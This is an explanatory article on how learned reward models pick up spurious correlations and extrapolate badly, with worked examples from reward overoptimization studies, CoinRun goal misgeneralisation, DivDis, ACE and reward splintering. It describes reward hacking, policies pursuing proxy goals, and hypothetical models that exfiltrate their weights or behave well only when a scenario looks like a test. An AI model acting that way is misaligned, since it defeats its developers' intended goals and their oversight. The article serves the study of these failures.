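# Spurious correlations and extrapolation in learned reward models

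## How a learned reward comes to measure the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to receive more of it. In a video game, the reward can be the game's own score. Most useful tasks come with no score, and nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply. Developers instead train a reward model, which scores behaviour, on human judgements or labelled examples. They then train a second system, the policy, to raise that score. The intended quantity is what the designers want the score to measure, but a finite set of examples can fit the intended quantity and something else equally well.

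*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues for separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. This approach assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, as with assessing a research paper compared with writing one.

Reward models are no longer the main training signal for large language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard is now the verifiable reward, such as an answer check in mathematics or a unit test in code, which allows much longer training. But no program can check a counselling reply or a short story, so learned rewards are still used for such tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training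 an open language model, uses an off-the-shelf reward model for these open-ended tasks.

### Training on preference pairs

People are poor at assigning numerical rewards directly, so reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one of which an annotator has labelled as better. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model described in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

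The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

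loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. A gap of 3 in the right direction costs 0.05, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 3.05. In the words of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this is "logistic regression on reward differences". Only differences enter. Add 100 to the score of every response to some prompt and the loss does not move, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

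In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the finished reward model to train a language model, called the policy. The policy starts as a copy of a model already tuned on good example answers. It writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β penalises this movement more heavily. The penalty is there because the reward model is most likely to be accurate on responses like those the starting model writes.

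Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is the starting model π₀ with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy:

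loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

Developers can minimise this directly on the preference pairs, without sampling or reinforcement learning. The policy still contains a reward, in the form of the log-ratio, and that reward is learned from the same kind of data, so it can go wrong in the same ways.

### Features that move together

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) list two common explanations for why a policy's score diverges from its real quality. One is spurious correlation in the training data. The other is extrapolation, in which the policy produces responses unlike any the reward model was trained on.

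A feature is any measurable property of a response, such as its length or accuracy. A core feature is relevant to the quantity the reward model is intended to measure, while a spurious feature predicts the training labels without being relevant to that quantity. A proxy is any quantity that correlates with the intended one in the training data but may not elsewhere.

Suppose that a reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of accuracy and length, each on a simple numerical scale:

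score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length

Annotators care about accuracy alone, so the right weights are 1 and 0. But in every training pair, the response with d more points of accuracy also has d more units of length. The score gap is then w₁d + w₂d, or (w₁ + w₂)d. The weights enter the loss only through their sum, and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data equally well. They disagree wildly about a response of accuracy 1 and length 10:

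| Weights (accuracy, length) | Score gap in a training pair with d = 2 | Accuracy 1, length 10 | Accuracy 4, length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 2, −1 | 2 | −8 | 4 |

Ordinary gradient descent starting with both weights at zero produces the weights in the second row, because each step changes both by the same amount. The resulting reward model has no errors on its training data, but it gives the long, inaccurate response a score of 5.5 and the accurate one a score of 4.

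Pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter would determine the two weights. If one response is more accurate by 1 and shorter by 1, the score gap is w₁ − w₂. Annotators who judge accuracy alone, with the usual noise, pick the more accurate response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. Together, w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1 give w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The even split, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, predicts 50% on these pairs and therefore has a higher loss. Ties, meaning pairs of equal quality that differ only in a spurious feature, provide the same kind of information.

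More pairs like the original ones would not help at all. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove a broader version of this for a simplified form of DPO. They show that when spurious features behave differently after training, the resulting error has two parts. The part due to limited data shrinks as the training set grows, but the part due to the weight on spurious features remains.

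### Values that training never contained

A reward model can extrapolate badly even when its only feature really does affect quality. Suppose that feature is length, in hundreds of words, and true quality is 6 × length − length². Quality rises from 0 for an empty answer to 5 at one hundred words, 8 at two hundred and a peak of 9 at three hundred, then falls back to 0 at six hundred. If the training pairs contain only answers of up to two hundred words, a reward model that can fit only a straight line will learn a slope between 3 and 5 per hundred words, say 4. It ranks every training pair correctly, because the longer answer is always better in that range. But it gives a six-hundred-word answer a score of 24, three times the highest score in training, when the answer's true quality is 0.

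The training range covers the values, and combinations of values, that the features take in the training data. A more flexible reward model could fit the curve more closely inside this range, but countless curves agree up to two hundred words and diverge after that. Beyond the range, the score is a guess determined by the model's form and training procedure.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on preferences between recorded movements of a simulated robot, generating the labels from a known true reward. One task was to feed a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrink together. The reward model learned to use the signed difference, which keeps falling below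 zero once the spoon passes the mouth. A robot trained on this reward model moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

This case involves both spurious correlation and extrapolation, because two features moved together in training and separated only where there were hardly any data. The combination of accuracy 1 and length 10 in the table above also lies outside the training range. The two failures often occur together in practice, but it is useful to distinguish them because they need different fixes. Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint velocities, helped greatly with a robot arm that had to reach a target. It did not help with the feeding robot, where the misread feature was relevant to the task.

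### What optimisation adds

A reward model with either flaw might do little harm if developers used it only to grade responses like those in its training data, but training a policy on it changes which responses occur. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a unit of length adds as much reward as a unit of accuracy, and padding an answer is usually easier than making it right. The policy therefore learns to pad, which breaks the correlation between length and accuracy that held in the training data. With the straight-line reward, every extra hundred words adds another 4 points without limit, so the policy moves beyond the training range as fast as the KL penalty allows. Raising the reward model's score without raising the intended quantity is called reward hacking.

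Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect under controlled conditions. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller reward models trained on those labels, and policies trained on the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell, along a curve that they fitted as

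R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient). The peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline set in later, but it still came.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both failures. If length goes with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length makes answers longer but no better. If length indicates quality within the training data but not beyond it, the link between score and quality weakens as the policy moves away from that data. They expect extrapolation to account for most of the downturn, and spurious correlation mostly to waste effort. That is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiment did not separate the two. Spurious correlation can also reduce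 quality when the policy gives up accuracy to gain length.

The pattern persists in current models. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The reward score rose throughout training, but the policy's score on an outside benchmark of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60% of its replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. In a parallel run on creative writing, nearly every story came to contain "galactic", whatever the prompt.

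DPO has the same problem. In 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, policies with loose KL limits did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The researchers illustrate why with an example that has three possible responses and two conflicting labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The DPO loss requires only that the first two responses be equally likely relative to the starting model. A policy can satisfy this by putting half the probability on each, but also, in the limit, by putting all the probability on the third response, which no annotator ever compared with anything.

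### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the fault

Developers normally test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of preference pairs held out from training that it ranks correctly. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% for new annotators. That is good evidence against overfitting to particular people, but no evidence about the failures above, because held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and share their correlations and range. All four rows of the table have the same accuracy on such a test, and the straight-line reward gets 100%.

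The robots bear this out. With 52,326 training pairs, the learned rewards ranked held-out pairs almost perfectly, and the policies that trained on them did badly:

| Task (Tien and colleagues) | Held-out accuracy of learned reward | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

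Poor reinforcement learning does not explain the gap. The learned reward gave the feeding robot's bad policy 277 points and the good policy 124, so training did produce a policy that the reward model scored highly.

The audit distribution is the fixed set of examples on which developers test a reward model. The policy-induced distribution is the set of responses that the policy produces after training on the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accurate prediction on the first does not guarantee accurate prediction on the second, and during RLHF the reward model scores only the policy's own output. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns for this reason that benchmark accuracy can mislead. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's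 performance, but reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no test on a fixed set of examples can tell in general whether correcting a reward model will improve the policy. They construct four situations that share a reward model, a correction to it and an audit distribution, and differ only in the starting policy. Every possible score on the audit distribution is the same in all four, even a score that uses the true reward, yet the correction improves the policy in some and harms it in others. The proof uses a simple mathematical setting, which is enough to rule out a general guarantee. Telling the cases apart requires training or selecting with the corrected reward and examining the results.

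The possible remedies fall into a few groups:

- Vary the data. Collect pairs in which core and spurious features come apart, or go on labelling the policy's own output while it trains. Leike and colleagues favour the latter, because agents learn to exploit a frozen reward model.
- Edit the data. Change one feature of an existing example while the others stay fixed, which gives a counterfactual example, or add ties.
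- Restrict the features. Remove the spurious ones from the reward model's input, where someone knows which they are.
- Keep several hypotheses. Train several reward models that fit the data equally well, and treat their disagreement as a warning.
- Stay inside the range. Penalise the policy for moving away from the training data. The record here is mixed: in Gao and colleagues' experiments the KL penalty worked much like stopping early, and a related penalty made Tien and colleagues' robots worse.

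## CoinRun: a coin that was always on the right

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin, dodging monsters and jumping over obstacles. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. In the standard game the coin always lies at the far right, against a wall.

In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end are the same task. The game uses no learned reward model, and it correctly rewards the agent only for reaching the coin. But the policy could learn either goal from that reward, just as a reward model could learn to favor either accuracy or length if its training data doesn't separate them.

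In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, giving them only the screen's pixels as input. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode. After training, the agents reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved it to random, reachable places, the agents still avoided the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

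### A capable policy with the wrong goal

The name for this failure is goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define it with two rewards and two sets of environments. R is the intended reward, E the training environments and E′ the test environments. Write π(R) for a policy that maximises R. A policy π misgeneralises if some other reward R′ exists for which

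in E: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

in E′: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) differs from π(R)

In CoinRun, R rewards getting the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. The policy acts to maximise R′ everywhere, but this looks like maximising R only in training.

An agent that broke down in new levels would not meet this definition, because its behaviour would not maximise anything recognisable. The difference matters because competence can make the outcome worse. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and had trained alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost little reward. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully, incurred repeated penalties and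 scored far below a random policy.

The definition gives no way to predict which of the two rewards a policy will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a policy to learn the proxy if the proxy is simpler than the intended goal or yields reward more often. They illustrate the second condition with a maze in which an agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting a key nearly always led to reward. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

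It is also hard to say exactly what R′ is. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic is the closest thing to a reward model in this set-up. Over 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall permeable. If the actor had learned the same thing as the critic, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, so correcting the critic alone might not have corrected the agent's behaviour.

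### How many coins have to move

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Random placement in 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues replicated the game with a different learning algorithm and varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels. Agents trained with the coin fixed at the end scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so they were collecting coins only by accident. But agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere.

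The second result is surprising because a coin in the middle of a level lies well outside the training range, where the last section gave reasons to distrust a learned reward. The small spread in coin positions presumably worked because it broke the correlation between reaching the coin and reaching the end. An agent that runs for the end will miss some coins even in the last fifth of a level, and it gets no reward when it does. Only "reach the coin" fits all the training levels. A policy that responds to the coin itself can then work wherever the coin is, provided the network still recognises it against a new background. For a spurious feature such as position, then, training needs enough variation to break the correlation, which may be much less than the variation the agent will eventually meet. Breaking a correlation does not help with a core feature whose effect bends outside the training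 range, like answer length in the earlier example.

How much the training data must vary to stop an agent from relying on a proxy depends on how much reward the agent loses by following it. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner. The mouse kept using location until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to any cheese nearby, so it loses little reward by doing so.

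*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which training can end with a policy that follows the proxy instead of the true goal. Scale rewards so that the best possible return in a level is at most 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behavior. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the proxy policy.

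Their experiments estimated how large α had to be in small maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to separate the proxy from the goal in two games and about 1% in a third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

The same paper tests a way to get by with fewer such levels. Define the regret of a policy π in a level θ as the gap between the best achievable return and the return that π gets:

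regret(π, θ) = max V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum over all policies π*

A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is not. If a second program picks the training levels with the highest regret, it will keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse goes for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments, the most flexible version of this method, given exact regret values, avoided the failure in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. When it had to estimate regret from past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because agents rarely reached a high score in the unusual levels, which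 made the estimates too low.

All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. A game provides a correct reward there, but a reward model trained on human judgements may not, because it has had few examples of rare situations to learn from.

### Several hypotheses from one set of labels

A developer who has examples of new situations but no labels for them can train for more than one solution. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced a method of this kind for classifiers, called DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their running example, every cow in a set of labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both get every label right. The two would disagree about a photograph of a cow in the desert, and developers often have plenty of such photographs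 without labels.

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own prediction. The loss has three parts:

loss = (errors on labelled data) + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads on unlabelled data) + λ₂ × (a balance term)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. The first part makes every head fit the labels. The second part pushes the heads towards independence, using mutual information to measure how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head that reversed every answer of another head on the new data would disagree completely while using the same feature. For two heads that each predict "cow" half the time, mutual information is 0.69 if they always agree, 0.69 if they always disagree, and 0 if they are independent. The balance term stops a head from differing in a trivial way,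 such as by calling every new picture a camel.

A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that gets them right. In tests where the spurious feature matched the label perfectly throughout training, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting beat two fine-tuning methods with 128. DivDis needs fewer labels because no one labels pictures on which the heads agree.

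But independence is also an assumption about the world. Two independent heads that each split the data evenly will disagree on half of it. If cows in the desert make up a twentieth of the unlabelled photographs, animal and background are not independent, and the loss pushes the heads away from the right pair of answers. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, a 2023 study of such methods outside their training distribution (OOD), found them highly sensitive to the make-up of the unlabelled data.

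### ACE and one bit of feedback

Armstrong and colleagues brought this approach to CoinRun, and with it a learned reward. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), belongs to the company Aligned AI. The agent went through the following steps:

1. It trained on ordinary levels with the coin on the right, and recorded which situations brought a reward and which did not. Each record held the last two screen images and the action taken.
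2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward information in these levels.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old records and produced two candidate reward functions. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and chose the one that showed success. This choice is one bit of information.
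5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A second version, the "prudent" agent, skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates. For comparison, the researchers also ran a standard agent, and a baseline that cycled at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and right. They tested the trained agents on 50,000 new levels:

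| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | n/a |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent (average of both candidates) | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| One bit of human feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

As the first row shows, a character moving blindly to the right will hit more than half the coins, so the standard agent's score of 59% is not evidence that it learned to seek them. Armstrong and colleagues attribute its small advantage over that baseline to better survival, and its play supports this explanation. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. The agent with human feedback turned back for that coin. The paper describes the gain from human feedback as more than fourfold, based on the two agents' margins over the baseline, 16.20 and 3.63 percentage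 points. Across all levels, the agent with human feedback had a success rate 12.57 percentage points higher than the standard agent's.

The prudent agent's result may be more useful because it needed no outside help. But averaging suits this game unusually well, since a character can often pick up the coin on its way to the right. When the candidate rewards call for incompatible actions, averaging them may produce a compromise that satisfies neither. Shah and colleagues raise a related worry that systems that act only when all their hypotheses agree may be too cautious to be useful.

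The paper's evidence supports a smaller claim than the solution to goal misgeneralisation promised in its title. It covers one game with two candidate goals, and the best score depended on a person who could recognise the right candidate at a glance. The paper reports no results for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 28% was achievable. It also calls ACE proprietary and doesn't explain the most important step, how the algorithm arrives at its two candidates.

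Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) have since filled part of that gap by publishing a version of the loss, for which a patent is pending, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. This version replaces the independence assumption with a minimum "mix rate", the share of unlabelled examples on which the candidate concepts disagree. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures, two heads and a minimum mix rate of 10%, the method finds the 50 pictures most likely to get a 0 from the first head and a 1 from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It trains the heads to give those answers more confidently, leaves the other 900 pictures alone, and repeats. Small initial differences between the heads grow into distinct concepts, and the method doesn't force the heads to disagree on pictures where both concepts give the same answer.

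On six image and text datasets, Daniels and colleagues varied the true mix rate from 10% to 100%. DivDis did best at 50%, as the argument about independence would suggest. ACE with a minimum of 10% beat the other methods when the true rate was 10%, but its performance fell as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, ACE did best at true rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. The developer therefore still has to know roughly how often the concepts diverge, although Daniels and colleagues also give a way to estimate this without labels. These were all binary classification tasks. Training a policy on the resulting reward, as in CoinRun, is a harder test because it encourages reward hacking.

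### Goals left over from earlier training

A CoinRun agent trains once, on one task, but current language models go through several stages of training with different objectives. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training in stages affects an agent's goals. Their agents searched mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young tested each of the 108 agents in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and counted how often the agent reached each object first over 100 episodes.

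The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a Bradley–Terry score for each agent, as a reward model does for responses. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Training had not required the agents to have stable preferences about objects they had never seen together.

Some features carried over more strongly than others, and shape usually counted for more than colour. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it would have alone.

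To predict such outcomes, Brown and Young developed a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers. An object with features φ has the value v = φ · Sw, where the matrix S records how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. Training on a goal raises that goal's value towards a target, 1/τ. If training runs to completion, the change is approximately

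w → w + [(1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

A simplified example with invented numbers reproduces all three patterns. The target is 5, every value starts at zero, and shape is twice as salient as colour. Salience counts twice in the formula, in learning and in valuing, so shape gets four-fifths of any increase and colour one-fifth. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. The same agent is then trained on a red ring. The ring already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training adds only 4 more points, 3.2 to "ring" and 0.8 to "red".

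| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Red | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

The agent now values a red ring at 5 and a red cross at 5.8. Offered both, it would choose the cross about 69% of the time, although the ring was the goal of its latest training.

Brown and Young fitted the full method to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. The evidence that the order of the stages matters is weaker, because a variant that ignored order predicted almost as well. Order has an effect but explains little of the variation.

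Shape does not seem to take priority over colour in every case. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Both they and Brown and Young used convolutional networks in mazes. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on the particular colours, shapes and training details. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per sequence, on a single architecture.

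Something similar happens in language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended values before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. When a preference dataset is consistent with two goals, then, the one a model learns may depend on an earlier training stage that the dataset's designers did not build.

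### Should training sets be broader?

If a few misplaced coins can fix CoinRun, chatbot developers might try the equivalent, as Seth Herd proposed in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026). Herd argues that developers mostly train models on conversations and small tasks, and hope the behaviour they learn will extend to decisions with much higher stakes. He would rather include such decisions in training. For example, a user might argue persuasively that the model should copy its weights out of the developer's control, or the model might encounter a chain of reasoning for believing that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions.

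Herd distinguishes variety in features that should affect the answer, such as the type of decision, from variety in features that should not, such as the length and setting of the conversation. Moving the coin adds variety of the second kind. He gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. If it is trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four falls between the training examples. A fork with two or six tines falls outside them on the dimension that matters, even if its material and lighting are familiar, and someone has to decide whether it should count as a fork at all. Herd expects that a small proportion of unusual examples would take few resources to add. He offers no experiment of his own, and says that little existing work tests the idea on alignment directly.

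CoinRun is encouraging only up to a point, because the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues consider knowing this the core difficulty, since many features stay fixed throughout training without anybody noticing. They give the hypothetical example of a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings the way its user prefers. In language, it is not even clear what the dimensions are, and there are so many that widening the training data modestly could leave the examples very thinly spread.

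Herd adds his own objection. Suppose most of a model's training rewards pursuing power, and a final stage trains it to conclude that it is a harmless assistant. A model that reasons well might notice the conflict and decide that the final stage was wrong about its goals. He thinks extra examples will help most when they agree with the rest of training. He also says they do not directly address mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model internally searches for ways to achieve an objective that may differ from the training objective.

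A model could also learn to behave well only when a scenario looks like a test. A dramatic scenario about stolen weights may not look much like ordinary use. If good behaviour earns reward mainly in scenarios that look staged, that look accompanies the intended feature throughout training, just as the right-hand side of the level accompanied the coin. Adding more scenarios that look staged in the same way would strengthen the correlation. The added examples would have to resemble real use closely enough that the model could not tell the two apart, and a developer would need a way to check that they did.

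## Smiles, survey clicks and a score bar: noticing that a reward has become ambiguous

Suppose an AI system's job is to talk to people and leave them happy. After each conversation the person clicks either "happy", which earns the system a reward of 1 from its designers, or "disappointed", which earns it 0. Stuart Armstrong, lead author of the CoinRun paper on ACE, uses this example to study how a system could detect, while running, that its reward has become ambiguous.

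Later the system learns to recognise smiles and finds that, in its old data, smiles and "happy" clicks nearly always occurred together. Its reward might depend on the clicks, the smiles or some mixture. This ambiguity does no harm as long as whatever raises one also raises the other. But some people smile and leave without filling in the survey, and some bored people click at random. Once the system has met enough of these people, it would have to act differently to pursue clicks than to pursue smiles, and the old labels are consistent with both goals.

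Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering. The system's picture of the world changes, and the features that defined a goal no longer occur together or no longer make sense. Reward splintering is the case where this leaves the reward itself unclear. Concept extrapolation means carrying a concept across such a change, and he calls it value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or a reward. In AXRP's *18* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, he takes some of his examples from physics. Energy has a recognisable successor in relativity, but temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot, and anyone who had built a goal on "temperature" would have to choose between them.

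New knowledge often does not make a reward ambiguous. A system that learns to tell whether people were already in a good mood can predict their clicks better, and this gives it no reason to doubt its reward. But a reward can become ambiguous when two goals conflict for the first time after training. Armstrong imagines a system that works as both a police officer and a social worker. Some of its training cases involved someone's happiness and others involved enforcing a law, but none involved both, so the labels do not determine what it should do when the two conflict. Learning more could even help here, because if the system finds that its designers' approval explains both sets of labels, it can apply approval to the new case. The system's growing power can also make its reward ambiguous, since "enforce the law" becomes much less clear once the system can change the law.

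### Putting a number on the ambiguity

Armstrong's proposal starts with a collection of candidate rewards r and gives each a weight according to how well it explains the labelled data:

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

Here R is the reward in the labels, d(r, R) measures how far the candidate r departs from those labels, and c(r) measures its complexity. Two candidates that match the labels perfectly, with complexities of 1 and 3, get weights of 0.37 and 0.05.

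Next, let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that the system could achieve if it pursued r and nothing else. The measure of divergence is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first term lets every candidate have its own best policy. The second asks for one policy that does as well as possible on the weighted mix. A single policy can never beat a set of specialists, so the difference is never negative, and it is zero when one policy is best for every candidate. In the happiness example, give smiles and clicks a weight of one half each, and suppose that the system has three policies to choose from:

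| Policy | Value if smiles are the reward | Value if clicks are the reward | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue smiles | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Pursue clicks | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The highest possible score on each candidate reward alone is 10, so the first term is 10. No policy scores more than 6 on the mix, so the divergence is 4. Before smiles and clicks stopped occurring together, one policy could have scored 10 on both, and the divergence would have been 0. Armstrong's system would classify its reward as splintered once the divergence passed some threshold.

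The threshold must suit the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the divergence by ten. A deeper limitation is that the sum covers only proposed candidates. If "smiles" is not among them, the measure stays at zero however many bored people click at random. The preference for simplicity can also favor a wrong candidate. If a wrong candidate fits as well as the right one and its complexity is lower by 2, it gets more than seven times the weight.

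Armstrong considers it harder to find the right candidate than to choose it from a list. He gave AXRP the example of a set of images that each show two zeros or two ones, stacked vertically. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A classifier could instead use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Only further images, even unlabelled ones, show which fragments can vary separately, and so which candidates are worth keeping.

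### Tanks, weather and the right question

The problem is older than these formulas. An often-told and probably apocryphal story describes a network that was trained to find tanks hidden among trees but learned to recognize the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on one day and those without on another. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) says the tanks were photographed on a cloudy day, while *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, says the day was sunny.

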